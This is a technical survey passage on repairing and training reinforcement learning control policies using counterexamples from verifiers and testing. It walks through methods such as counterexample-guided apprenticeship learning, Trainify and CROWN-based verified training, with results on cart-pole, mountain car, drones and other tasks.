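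When an expert is available to answer queries, the algorithm still has to choose which state to ask about. In *Formal Policy Learning from Demonstrations for Reachability Properties* (2019), a falsifier searches for an initial state from which the policy fails to reach its goal. The algorithm then follows the failing run forwards to the first state where the policy takes an action the demonstrator could not have chosen, and sends that state to the demonstrator. This finds the first questionable decision without running the dynamics backwards, but it requires an expert whose actions are worth comparing with.

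### Start states from testing

Failures for practice need not come from a verifier. Testing can supply them too, though without a proof at the end.

The simplest source of these situations is training itself. In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024) record the state one step before each violation and draw a small box around it. Each later episode starts in one of these boxes with probability ε, which shrinks as training goes on, and otherwise from an ordinary starting state. The paper proves that, in the worst case, this mixture keeps the same lower bound on improvement per update as the standard algorithm, TRPO, but the bound applies to reward, not safety. Going back one step may be enough for a slow robot that can turn away from a wall, but it would not help the speeding car.

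In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues look for states in which the policy does worse than it could. Finding the best possible result from a state usually takes too much computation, so they compare pairs of states in which one is easier by construction. For example, a road should never be harder to drive on after one car is removed. If the policy repeatedly gets less reward in the easier state, that state counts as a bug, and the trainer adds it to a pool of possible starting states. The share of training episodes that start from this pool rises when rewards are steady and falls when they fluctuate.

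The number of bugs fell clearly in two of the six domains (Lunar Lander and a highway simulator) and slightly in two others, while results in the remaining two were mixed. Training also produced high-reward policies somewhat less often. Eniser and colleagues suspect two causes for the weaker results. In hard tasks, after training on bugs, the policy quickly forgot how to act from ordinary starts and had to relearn it. Where there were few bugs, the policy risked overfitting to them.

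In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) combine failing states with demonstrations. They first search for a successful run through a task and note each point where the search had to turn back from a dead end. From such a *boundary state*, some continuations fail but at least one succeeds, so a test that starts there is always possible to pass. When the agent fails a test, they collect safe behaviour near that state from a large set of varied successful runs. They then retrain the agent on these examples, raising their share gradually so that its behaviour does not change too abruptly.

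They tested this on Super Mario Bros, comparing the repaired agent with one that kept training for the same total number of episodes. In the third level, longer training did not make the agent safer. One round of repair removed nearly all test failures, but the agent still earned little reward because it got stuck at a point the tests did not cover. A second round, with examples from that point, fixed this.

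In the fourth level, the first round of repair made the agent less safe overall. It corrected most of the original failures but caused new ones elsewhere, as retraining can when it changes the whole network. After a second round on both the old and new failures, only one test still failed, in three of the five runs.

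## Putting counterexamples into the reward or the constraints

Extra practice works well when the reward already favours the safe action and the agent hasn't learned it yet. When the reward favours the unsafe action, as on the wet patch, the optimisation problem itself has to change. That means using the counterexample either to adjust the reward until it no longer favours the unsafe action or to add a constraint that the new policy has to meet.

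### How flawless demonstrations teach an unsafe policy

In apprenticeship learning, no one writes the reward down. An expert demonstrates the task, and the learner infers a reward from the demonstrations and looks for a policy that does well under it. Zhou and Li extend an algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = ω · f(s)

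Here f(s) lists the features of state s, such as its closeness to the goal, each as a number between 0 and 1. The learner doesn't know the weights ω, except that the vector has length at most 1. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

μ(π) = E[ f(s₀) + γ f(s₁) + γ² f(s₂) + … ]

Because the reward is linear, the policy's expected return is ω · μ(π). A policy whose feature expectations match the expert's therefore has the same expected return as the expert, whatever the true weights are. If they match only approximately, the two returns differ by at most the distance between their feature expectations. The learner can stop once that distance is below a tolerance ε, even if it never identifies the true weights.

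Zhou and Li show how this goes wrong on an 8 × 8 grid where 20% of the agent's moves are random. The expert's policy has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. They gave the learner 10,000 demonstrations by this expert, all of which reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. The inferred reward was high near the goal and nearly uniform elsewhere. The policy learned from it had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell.

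About a quarter of the expert's runs would have failed, so the demonstrations were a selected sample. This is common in practice, since nobody wants to crash a vehicle for a demonstration. The tolerance, ε, probably made the problem worse. In Zhou and Li's experiments, ε was 10 and γ was 0.99, so the total for one feature could reach 100. Two steps through unsafe cells change each of the grid's four feature totals by at most 2, which is well within the tolerance if the agent then settles at the goal.

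### Pushing the reward away from counterexamples

Their remedy, counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning, uses the model checker to supply the missing failures. When a policy violates the probability bound, a generator returns a counterexample with as few failing paths as possible. Averaging the features along those paths gives a vector μ(c), which the learner can compare with the expert's μ_E and with the vectors of other policies. It then chooses the weights by solving:

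```
maximise over ω:

   min over π, π′, c of   ω · [ k (μ_E − μ(π)) + (1 − k) (μ(π′) − μ(c)) ]
```

Here π and π′ range over the policies that have passed the check so far, and c ranges over the counterexamples. The first term favours a reward under which the expert scores higher than the best safe policy, which draws the next policy towards the expert. The second favours a reward under which the worst safe policy scores higher than every counterexample. The number k, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms, and k = 1 gives ordinary apprenticeship learning.

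For example, suppose the two features are closeness to the goal and closeness to a hazard. The expert's totals are (8, 1). The only safe policy so far stays at the start and collects (0, 0). The failing paths average (2, 4). With one safe policy and one counterexample, the best ω is the vector in square brackets, scaled to length 1.

| k | Vector in brackets | Weight on the goal | Weight on the hazard |
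|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 1) | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | (3, −1.5) | 0.89 | −0.45 |
| 0 | (−2, −4) | −0.45 | −0.89 |

With k = 1, the reward slightly favours being near the hazard, because the expert sometimes passes it. With k = 0, the agent avoids the goal as well as the hazard, because the failing paths were heading towards the goal. The middle setting rewards the goal and penalises the hazard, as the designer intended.

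The right k depends on the task, so the algorithm searches for it. It starts with k = 1 and a lower limit of 0. In each round it computes the best policy for the current reward and sends it to the model checker. If the policy is unsafe, the algorithm lowers k part of the way to the lower limit (halfway, in the experiments). If the policy is safe, the algorithm adds it to the safe set, raises the lower limit to the current k, and resets k to 1 to look for a policy closer to the expert. The search stops when a safe policy comes within ε of the expert, or when k has almost reached the lower limit and the policy is still unsafe. In the second case the algorithm returns the safe policy closest to the expert.

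The theorem behind the method assumes an initial policy π₀ that satisfies the specification. The output π* then also satisfies it, and

‖μ_E − μ(π*)‖ ≤ ‖μ_E − μ(π₀)‖

The proof is short. Only policies that pass the check can enter the safe set, and π₀ is in it from the start. The algorithm returns either a safe policy within ε of the expert or the member of the set closest to the expert. Zhou and Li also prove that the search over k ends.

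"No worse than the initial policy" is a weak guarantee, though. The initial policy may never leave the start, and in the worst case the algorithm returns that policy. The guarantee also compares policies by their distance from the expert in feature space, and a closer policy can still earn less under the true weights because the distance only limits how large the shortfall can be.

### What tighter bounds cost

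On the grid, the corrected policy had an unsafe probability of 19.0% under a 20% bound and 4.2% under a 5% bound. It was safer than the expert in both cases. The reward inferred under the 20% bound was low in the unsafe cells, as in the true reward map.

The cart-pole results show the price more clearly. The first row is plain imitation, whose 49.1% was the figure that average return had hidden.

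| Bound | Unsafe probability | Mean steps balanced | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 49.1% | 165 | 2 |
| 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 10 |
| 25% | 9.3% | 136 | 14 |
| 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 10 |
| 15% | 6.9% | 118 | 22 |
| 10% | 7.2% | 136 | 22 |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 | 50 |

Every policy met its bound, usually by a wide margin. With the 10% bound, the pole stayed up for 82% as long as under imitation, and the unsafe probability fell to about a seventh of its value under imitation. With the 5% bound, the search ran to its limit of 50 rounds and ended on a policy whose unsafe probability was less than a hundredth of the bound, but which balanced the pole for only half as long. The search doesn't find the best trade-off, since the policy from the 25% bound was both safer and better at balancing than the one from the 20% bound.

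In the mountain-car task, Zhou and Li added speed limits near both edges of the track and gave the car 66 steps to reach the top. The policy learned by imitation reached the top in 54 steps but broke a limit with probability 69.2%. With a 30% bound on that probability, the learned policy broke a limit with probability 18.9% and reached the top in 64 steps. With a 20% bound, the car never reached the top.

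These results depend on features that distinguish unsafe states from their neighbours. Otherwise, no choice of weights can penalise the unsafe states without also penalising the neighbours. The search also needs a safe policy to start from, which is usually easy to supply if one exists. For cart-pole and mountain car, the theorem holds only for the model built from samples, not for the simulator that gave the mean steps.

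### Constraints from a safety critic

Apprenticeship learning with a model checker needs a finite model and a reward that is linear in known features, and many deep reinforcement learning agents have neither. In *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024), Boetius and Leue propose a way to repair such an agent after training. A counterexample may be a start state from which the agent behaves unsafely only many steps later. Repairing the agent requires information about how changing the network's weights would change that outcome, but there may be no usable gradient through the environment.

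A *safety critic* fills the gap. It is a second network that estimates how unsafe the future will be, for instance the probability C(s, a) of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. It resembles the Q-values that estimate future return, and gradients can pass through it. Each counterexample sᵢ can then become a constraint on a single decision:

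C(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) ≤ d

A gradient-based optimiser searches for weights that let the agent do its task while satisfying every such constraint. Each new counterexample adds a constraint, and the earlier ones remain in force.

The algorithm has to repair the critic along with the agent, because a counterexample may show that the critic is wrong. Suppose the wet-floor agent hurries, but the critic was trained on few accidents and estimates the risk from the start state at 0.12 when it is really 0.2. The estimate already satisfies the constraint C ≤ 0.15, so the optimiser changes nothing, the verifier returns the same counterexample, and the loop never ends. The critic's estimates also apply to only one policy. Once the agent switches to walking slowly, the true risk is 0.12, and a critic that still outputs 0.2 would make the optimiser change the policy further when it doesn't need to.

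Boetius and Leue left experiments to future work, and none seem to have appeared since. The nearest evidence comes from methods similar in one respect. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) reports successfully repairing neural policies together with the learned certificates meant to prove them safe, so correcting two networks at once is feasible. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) uses learned models of a robot's behaviour to adjust its policy offline, which reduces the need for long simulations. Neither paper shows whether a safety critic would be accurate enough at the counterexamples, where it probably had little training data.

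### Correcting the moments before a failure

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (2021), search for failures with Bayesian optimisation instead of a verifier. Bayesian optimisation is a technique for finding the minimum of a function that is slow to evaluate. Here, the function's inputs are starting conditions and physical parameters, such as the mass and length of the pole. Its output is the safety margin of the resulting run, which is negative if the run breaks a rule. A statistical model fitted to the runs so far predicts the margin for every untried setting and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The search then tries the setting with the greatest expected reduction in the lowest margin found. After a failure, it excludes the surrounding region and continues elsewhere.

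Each search could run up to 200 evaluations. In trained policies with high rewards, it found about 174 failures on cart-pole, 80 on Pendulum, and 41 each on BipedalWalker and LunarLander. The cart-pole number is probably so high because the search varied masses and forces that had stayed fixed in training. In some LunarLander failures, the craft landed too far from the flags but smoothly enough to earn a reward above 200.

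The repair has three steps:

1. In each failing run, find the first state where the policy's action breaks the specification, and go back to the states before it.
2. Starting from there, train a separate sub-policy on the task reward plus a penalty for violations.
3. Collect runs in which the sub-policy stays safe, and update the original policy so that it becomes more likely to take the same actions.

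The third step adapts PPO, a standard learning algorithm that limits how far one update can move a policy. PPO normally compares an action's probability before and after the update and multiplies the ratio by an estimate of how good the action was. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta instead divide the original policy's probability for the action by the sub-policy's, call the result r, and count every corrected action as equally good:

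maximise min( r, clip(r, 1 − η, 1 + η) )

This raises the original policy's probability of the corrected action until it is slightly above the sub-policy's. Past that point the expression is constant, so the update no longer raises the probability.

They compared the refined policy with three policies trained from scratch with a penalty for violations. One was trained on ordinary runs, one only on counterexamples and one on both. The table gives the failures found in each policy, with the training steps in brackets.

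| Task | Ordinary runs | Counterexamples only | Both | Refined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 179 (900K) | 52 (150K) | 0 (1M) | 0 (230K) |
| Pendulum | 89 (1.6M) | 102 (850K) | 0 (1.8M) | 89 (870K) |
| BipedalWalker | 45 (7.5M) | 145 (2.8M) | 41 (8M) | 0 (2.82M) |
| LunarLander | 42 (1.1M) | 18 (400K) | 5 (1.2M) | 0 (420K) |

The Pendulum entry for the refined policy may be a copying error, since it is identical to the figure in the first column and conflicts with the paper's text, which reports no remaining counterexamples after 200 rounds of search. On the other tasks, refinement did at least as well as training on both kinds of run did, and clearly better on BipedalWalker. The original policy is worth keeping because policies trained only on counterexamples had more failures on Pendulum and BipedalWalker than policies that had never seen a counterexample.

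The step counts for refinement leave out the training of the original policy, so the saving applies only if a trained policy already exists. A count of zero means only that a falsifier found no counterexamples in 200 attempts. The method needs a safety margin that varies smoothly with the run, and it can't handle temporal specifications.

Like other retraining, these updates can change behaviour far from the failures, so Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta compare the states that the old and new policies visit. The average distance was 1.3 for cart-pole and about 11 for Pendulum and BipedalWalker. Without a scale for each task, we can't tell much from these distances about how much reward the policy lost.

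### When a penalty is as good as a constraint

With a penalty, each violation reduces the reward, and the learner weighs that loss against the rest of the reward. A constraint rules out any policy that violates it, however well the policy scores. A large enough penalty can sometimes have the same effect, depending on the shape of the penalty function.

Suppose a car would do best at one unit over the speed limit, and its loss is (x − 1)² when it is x units over. With a quadratic penalty ρx², the best choice is x = 1/(1 + ρ), which is over the limit for every finite ρ. With a linear penalty ρx that applies only above the limit, the best choice is x = 0 once ρ reaches 2. *CSPO* (2026) states the general rule that smooth penalties typically match the constraint only as ρ goes to infinity, while certain penalties with a kink at the limit can match it at a finite ρ. It also states that large coefficients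 make training noisier and can make the agent overcautious.

*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studies agents whose objective also rewards varied actions. It proves that, for any tolerance, a large enough penalty makes the optimal policy safe to within that tolerance and keeps it close to the best constrained policy wherever safety is still possible. This suggests that the overcaution comes from imperfect training rather than from the penalty. But the theorem guarantees only that a large enough penalty exists, so the designer still has to find it.

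Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty automatically, raising it while the agent violates the constraint and lowering it when the agent is well within the constraint. *FAITH* (2026) points out that safety and reward still compete within the same policy update, so progress on one can undo progress on the other. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), an agent with this kind of penalty committed violations at a rate of up to 35.4% on a simulated quadrotor at its best checkpoint. The rate was 59.35% by the end of training. The same study's agent with a hard override on unsafe actions had no violations and did better at the task, which was to go as long as possible between control updates.

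A constraint of this sort also usually limits an average, so the agent can satisfy it while still failing from a particular starting state. A constraint made from a counterexample specifies the state where the decision has to change. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends combining penalties to shape learning with a strict filter on the deployed agent's actions. Strict methods need an accurate model, and penalties are good enough where violations do no lasting harm.

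### What happens to behaviour that was already good

In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (2026), Cascioli, Jain and colleagues test both ideas on the same failures. Their policies add up the scores from about 20 decision trees and take the action with the highest total. The researchers look for *faults*, actions that may take the agent from a state where it could still guarantee safety to one where it can't. An optimiser then makes the smallest total change to the trees' scores that lets some other action outscore the faulty one in every state where a fault was found. For example, if hurrying is the fault and scores 1.2, and walking slowly scores 1.0, a total change of just over 0.2 is enough.

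The alternative is to add an extra tree for each fault, which imposes a large penalty on the faulty action in that one state. The penalty acts on that decision and not on the reward, so it leaves all other behaviour, good or bad, unchanged. In a logistics task based on work at Airbus, the original policy was unsafe from every start tested. The constraints made it safe from all of them and raised the share of runs reaching the goal from 69% to 100%. With penalties for the same 2,574 faults, the policy was still unsafe from every start.

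The constraints corrected unseen faults because many states share the same scores, but this sharing also means they can damage good decisions. In one block-stacking task, only 1.3% of starts were unsafe before correction. The constraints removed those failures, but the share of runs reaching the goal fell from 92% to 37% because the policy began to loop. The single-state penalties kept the goal rate at 93% and left 0.9% of starts unsafe. In most of the other tasks the constraints did no such damage, and six of the corrected policies passed a full safety proof.

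Kresse and colleagues avoid the shared scores by giving each small region of states its own action. For each failing region, ReachECO's constraints list the actions that allow a safe continuation. A solver picks one action per region to satisfy every constraint, preferring actions close to the original. If two constraints require different actions in the same region, the search goes back to an earlier step. In the cruise-control task, all five repaired controllers passed verification, and their mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the controllers with a reward for satisfying the specification, training was unstable, some runs lost much of their reward, and no controller was safe in every test run.

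Changing a network as little as possible may not protect its good behaviour. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, train a policy on the corrections of a backup safety controller while keeping it close to the original. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, argue that a small change in the weights can still break a correct decision. They divided the starting states of each task into regions, verified each region before and after repair, and counted the proofs that no longer held. On mountain car, two imitation methods, including Zhou and Gao's, lost about 90% of the verified regions. Reward-based repair with SAC, a common learning algorithm, lost 89.1%. The imitation methods had very little to learn from on this task, because their controller could solve only 2 of 8,173 failing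 starts. On an underwater-vehicle task with more data, they lost no verified regions.

Lu and colleagues' own method, ISAR, makes random changes to the network and scores each one by how far the runs are from violating the specification. The score falls steeply as any sampled run from a verified region approaches a violation, and ISAR rejects every change that makes one of these runs fail. Sampling can't prove that a region still meets the specification, so the verifier checks all the regions again at the end. ISAR lost no verified region in either task, and it repaired 81.4% of the failing regions for the underwater vehicle and 23.5% for mountain car.

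The group's earlier paper, *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023), reports that repair without this protection broke 9 of 141 verified regions for the underwater vehicle and 29 of 366 for mountain car. On mountain car, however, the unprotected repair fixed 189 failing regions, compared with 123 under protection, and finished with more verified regions in total, 485 compared with 469. ISAR protects only what the verifier has proved. Before the repair, 11 mountain-car regions had neither a proof nor a known failure, and the counts imply that 10 of them failed afterwards.

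## Training a policy that is easier to verify

A policy can be safe and still fail verification. In the earlier example, a cart starting at a position x between 0 and 1 moved left by x/2, so it could never reach the drop beyond −0.3, but a crude verifier still reported a violation. Extra practice won't help here, because there is no failure to learn from. Splitting the starting range removed the false alarm, but for a neural network that controls several variables over many steps, the range may have to be split into too many pieces.

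The alternative is to change the policy. If the cart moves left by x/4, the same crude arithmetic gives a range from −0.25 to 1, and the proof succeeds without a split. The cart was already safe, and the change makes its safety easier to prove. But the cart also moves half as far, which could matter for its task. Several training methods are designed to make this tradeoff.

### One action for each box

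The hardest part of verifying a policy is usually working out what its neural network can output over a whole region of states. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian et al., 2022) avoids this by dividing the state space into boxes and training the network on the boxes instead of the states. For a state with n variables, the network has 2n inputs, the lower and upper limits of the box in each variable. In the mountain-car task, the state is a position and a velocity. A car at position 0.13 with velocity 0.007 might lie in the box with positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02, so the network receives 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.02. Any other state in that box produces the same four inputs and therefore the same action. The car still moves through continuous states, and the learning algorithm needs no other change.

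The verifier can now treat the network as a black box and build a finite graph:

1. Start with the box that contains the initial state.
2. Ask the network for its action in that box.
3. For each variable, compute the smallest and largest value that this action can produce from any state in the box.
4. Draw an edge to every box that the resulting range overlaps.
5. Repeat from step 2 for each new box until there are none left.

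The graph over-approximates the real system, so any ACTL property that an ordinary model checker proves for the graph also holds in the real system. Jin and colleagues can therefore check requirements such as "stay in the safe region until you reach the target". The method needs a known model of the dynamics and a deterministic policy.

### Splitting a box in the mountain-car task

When the model checker finds a violation, Trainify splits the boxes where it occurs. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with the box above. Suppose the network pushes the car to the right with an action of 0.001. After one step,

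p′ = p + v

v′ = v + 0.001 − 0.0025 cos(3p)

The new position is between 0 and 0.22. Over this box, cos(3p) falls from 1 to about 0.825, so the new velocity is between −0.0015 and 0.0189. (The paper gives −0.0035 to 0.0165, apparently because of a sign error in the action.) These ranges overlap the box, so the graph has an edge from the box to itself. A path could follow that edge forever, so the model checker would report that the car may never reach the hilltop at p = 0.45.

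Trainify halves the box only along the variables that appear in the failed property. The hilltop property involves only position, so the new boxes cover positions from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 0.2, and both keep the full velocity range. Halving every variable would produce four boxes here and 2ⁿ for n variables, so 16 for cart-pole, which has four.

The split makes the graph more precise, since a car in the left half can now reach only 0.12 in one step instead of 0.22. It also lets the network choose a different action in each half, so the policy can become more detailed where it failed.

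Splitting only some variables keeps the graph small, but it can leave the cause of a false alarm in place. The left half still has an edge to itself because its velocity range includes cars that hardly move. Splitting position further won't remove this edge, but narrowing the velocity range would, so for this property the designer has to start with a grid that is fine enough in velocity.

Some of the violations are spurious, but Trainify doesn't test which ones. It would have to trace each violation back to a real initial state, and a box doesn't record which of its states the path came from. An unnecessary split requires another round of training and checking and makes the graph larger, but the false alarm may disappear in the finer graph. Jin and colleagues also say that the extra refinement improves the policy's performance.

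The paper is inconsistent about what happens to the network after a split. Its introduction says the method *retrains* the system, while its description of the loop says training *resumes*. Resuming fits the design better because a box always enters the network as 2n numbers, so the existing network can accept the new boxes and keep everything it has learned.

### Results on six control tasks

Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on mountain car, cart-pole, a pendulum, Tora (a cart on a spring), and two small nonlinear systems called B1 and B2. They varied the networks and properties to make 16 cases. The model checker verified all 16, and simulation found no violations.

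For comparison, they trained the same networks conventionally. Their own verifier couldn't check these policies, which don't assign a single action to each box, so they used Verisig 2.0, a tool that computes the states a neural controller can reach. It verified 8 of the 16 cases.

| Result from Verisig 2.0 | Cases | Cases with violations in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 8 | 0 |
| Unknown | 2 | 2 |
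| Property not supported | 6 | 1 |

The comparison of 16 with 8 overstates the difference. Verisig could handle only ten cases and verified eight. In the other two, the policy on B2 sometimes missed its target, so no sound verifier could have proved it correct. Trainify produced policies that it could verify, but this experiment contains no clear case of a safe conventional policy that failed verification only because the approximation was too loose.

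Training with boxes sacrificed little reward. Across ten networks, Trainify's average reward was higher in four cases, equal in four and lower in two, both on B2, by 3 points (for example, −29 against −26). Its policies also lost reward more slowly when the researchers added noise to the states, because a slightly disturbed state often stays in the same box. Training took somewhat longer because the program has to look up a box at every step.

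These are all small systems, and Jin and colleagues say that higher-dimensional systems will need better abstractions than plain boxes. The proof also covers the network only together with its final set of boxes, so a developer has to deploy both.

### Measuring how far a proof misses

A failing box shows where a proof failed but not how close it came to succeeding. A verifier that computes *reachable sets*, which contain every state the system can be in at each step, can measure this as the distance between those sets and the unsafe region. Training can then increase that distance.

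Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Verification in the Loop*, use this idea for controllers that must reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe region. They define two scores for the controller's parameters θ:

```
d_unsafe(θ) = −(size of the overlap)    if the reachable set touches the unsafe region
              (distance between them)²  otherwise

d_goal(θ)   = size of the overlap         if the reachable set touches the goal
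              −(distance between them)²   otherwise

maximise  d_unsafe(θ) + λ · d_goal(θ)     with both scores positive
```

Most reachability tools don't provide gradients, so the algorithm estimates them. It changes the parameters slightly in both directions, runs the verifier on each version and compares the scores:

slope ≈ [d(θ + p) − d(θ − p)] / 2p

For example, suppose the cart moves left by kx, where k is the parameter to train. The crude verifier gives a range from −k to 1, which overlaps the drop by k − 0.3 whenever k is above 0.3. The safety score is −0.2 at k = 0.5, −0.1 at k = 0.4 and −0.3 at k = 0.6, so the slope is −1 and the algorithm lowers k. Once k is below 0.3, the proof succeeds. A simulation would have given no reason to change k, because every simulated cart was already safe.

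Wang and colleagues also tried a score based on Wasserstein distance. The score treats the final reachable set and the goal as evenly spread material and measures how far, on average, the material would have to move to turn one into the other. It can distinguish reachable sets that overlap the goal equally. For example, if the goal is [4, 5], the reachable ranges [4, 5] and [2, 7] both overlap it by 1 and get the same geometric score, but only the first guarantees that the system ends in the goal. Their Wasserstein distances from the goal are 0 and 1, so the Wasserstein score favours the first.

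The researchers tested both scores on two tasks. In cruise control, a car approaching a slower one has to brake before the gap becomes too small and then settle at a longer distance. In the other, a controller steers the Van der Pol oscillator, a two-variable system, around an unsafe region to a target. Training took 55 to 65 updates on average and ended with verified controllers. In 500 simulated runs of each task, every controller stayed safe and reached the goal.

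After training, the algorithm searches for the part of the starting set from which it can prove that the system reaches the goal. On the oscillator, it could prove this for the whole starting set with the Wasserstein score, but for only 60% of it with the geometric score. This may be because the Wasserstein score favors narrow sets, although this is only one example.

The conventional learner, DDPG, needed more than 13,000 iterations, and the verifier returned "unknown" for both of its controllers. The cruise controller actually failed from about 1 in 500 starts, and the oscillator controller missed the goal in about a fifth of the runs. Update counts are a poor comparison, though, because each of Wang and colleagues' updates runs the verifier at least twice. The cruise-control comparison was also between their two-parameter linear rule and a small neural network, because DDPG failed to learn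 a linear rule.

A looser verifier can be good enough for training. On the oscillator, a tighter setting reduced the number of updates from about 55 to 40, but each update took 115 seconds instead of 86, so the total time was almost the same. But if the approximation is much too loose, changing the policy's parameters may not change the reachable set, and the algorithm has no gradient to follow. This happened when Wang and colleagues tried to train a neural network for cruise control over 75 steps. They instead used a network for the first 6 steps to avoid a collision and a linear rule for the next 50 to reach the goal.

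### Optimising in the proof space

A proof can fail because the bounds are loose, because the policy is unsafe, or because the system breaks the rule between two control steps, where a learner that samples only at those steps would miss it. Searching for a policy in the verifier's *proof space* handles all three causes with one loss, which is the worst violation by any state in the computed reachable sets, including states that the real system never visits. When the specification combines two conditions, the loss is the larger of the two violations if both conditions must hold and the smaller if either is enough.

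When this loss is zero, the policy is verified, because the reachable sets contain every state the real system can reach. In the cart example, the loss is k − 0.3 when k is above 0.3 and zero otherwise.

Researchers have used this approach to train small programs that use if-then conditions to choose between a few linear rules. They replace each hard condition with a smooth one so that small parameter changes have gradual effects, then estimate the gradient by running the verifier on slightly altered programs. On a set of standard control tasks, about half of the programs passed the check immediately. The others performed well in tests, but approximation errors prevented a proof. Training in the proof space reduced their loss to zero. These cases are better evidence than the DDPG comparison that loose bounds can make a policy fail its check even when it performs well, and that training can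 fix this. Success is not guaranteed in general, because the search may settle on a program whose loss is still positive.

### Verified bounds over longer horizons

Estimating gradients by running the verifier on altered policies becomes slow and noisy for networks with thousands of weights. Newer methods use verifiers whose bounds can be differentiated. CROWN, for example, encloses each nonlinear function in a network between two straight lines. For a common unit that outputs max(0, x), with x between −1 and 3, the upper line can be 0.75(x + 1) and the lower line 0. Combining such lines through all the layers gives upper and lower bounds on the network's output. Because these bounds are formulas in the weights, standard training software can calculate how each weight affects them in one backward pass.

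Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, use these bounds to train policies that maximise reward and are provably safe for the first K steps from every permitted start. They add a term to the loss of an ordinary safe-learning algorithm:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (violation by the verified bounds)

For an obstacle between a and b and a reachable range from l to u, the violation is

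max(u − a, 0) × max(b − l, 0)

If the obstacle lies between 2 and 3, a reachable range from 1 to 2.5 has a violation of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Reducing the upper limit to 2.1 lowers the violation to 0.2, and it is zero when the upper limit is 2 or less.

The bounds become looser with each step, so it is hard to train for a long horizon from the start. Wu and colleagues therefore lengthen it gradually:

1. Divide the starting region into cells and set k = 1.
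2. Train until the verifier proves every cell safe at step k, or until the attempts run out.
3. Save the cells that came close to a violation and include them in all later training.
4. Increase k by one and return to step 2, until k reaches K.

The saved cells help prevent training for step 30 from undoing the safety of step 10. To limit memory use, the algorithm also divides long horizons into intervals and uses the bounds at the end of one interval as the starting bounds for the next. Only the last interval needs a backward pass. For a 20-step horizon in lane following, this reduced the time for 20 rounds of training on one cell from 186 seconds to 25.

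Some cells may still have no proof at the end. Wu and colleagues group these cells by the type of violation, such as a collision with a particular obstacle, and fine-tune a copy of the policy for each group. At run time, the starting state determines which copy to use. For a drone in three dimensions, one policy was provably safe from 74.7% of the starting region, and several policies together covered all of it.

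The baselines are five safe-learning algorithms that don't train on verified bounds. The table lists the best baseline result in each column, so the longest proof and the highest reward may come from different algorithms.

| Task | Verified steps | Best baseline | Reward | Best baseline reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Vehicle avoidance | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
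| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D drone | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The proofs cover only a small part of each 500-step episode. The drones act every 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps are one second of flight and 15 steps are 0.3 seconds. Wu and colleagues sampled 10 million starts per task and found no violation over a whole episode, but beyond the verified horizon this is only evidence from testing. The proofs also apply to small neural networks that approximate the dynamics, so they hold for a real drone only to the extent that the networks match its dynamics.

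In three of the five tasks, the reward was within 3% of the best baseline or above it. In lane following, it was 44% lower. The baseline with a reward of 383 was already verified for 80 steps from 99.8% of the starting region, so most of the lost reward was given up to verify the remaining 0.2%. Wu and colleagues also added a large penalty for unsafe states when they trained this controller, which may account for some of the loss.

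### Tighter bounds without different behaviour

The cart had to move less before the crude verifier could prove it safe. A more complex policy may have other ways to tighten the bounds, since many different sets of weights can produce nearly the same behaviour. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) tested this on a unicycle model steering towards a goal. The policy learns from CROWN's reachable boxes alone, without a reward from the environment. Separate terms in the loss pull the boxes' centres towards the goal, penalise overlap with obstacles, and penalise the boxes' total volume.

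One experiment compared two policies trained with different weights on volume (4 and 0.05) but otherwise identically. The sampled paths were almost identical, but CROWN's bounds were much tighter for the policy with the larger weight, so at least in this example, better bounds didn't require noticeably different behaviour. This comparison isolates the effect of training for verifiability better than one between different learning algorithms does.

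The form of the policy also mattered, and a simpler policy is not always easier to verify. With a linear policy, the unicycle avoided the obstacles in every sampled run, but its reachable boxes touched one of them, so the proof failed. A neural network with three hidden layers reached the goal in 24 steps, and its boxes stayed clear of both obstacles. Chaudhury and colleagues also tried Wang and colleagues' estimated gradients, which worked on the oscillator and cruise control but not on the unicycle. On the oscillator, training with CROWN's gradients took about a quarter as long as training with the estimated ones.

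The same approach can sometimes produce a proof that holds for unlimited time. Chaudhury and colleagues added a loss that penalizes changes in the reachable box late in the run. In one unicycle task, the box at step 23 lay entirely inside the box at step 22. Every state in the earlier box therefore leads back into it, so the system can never leave. The penalty only encourages this outcome, so the verifier still has to check the finished policy.

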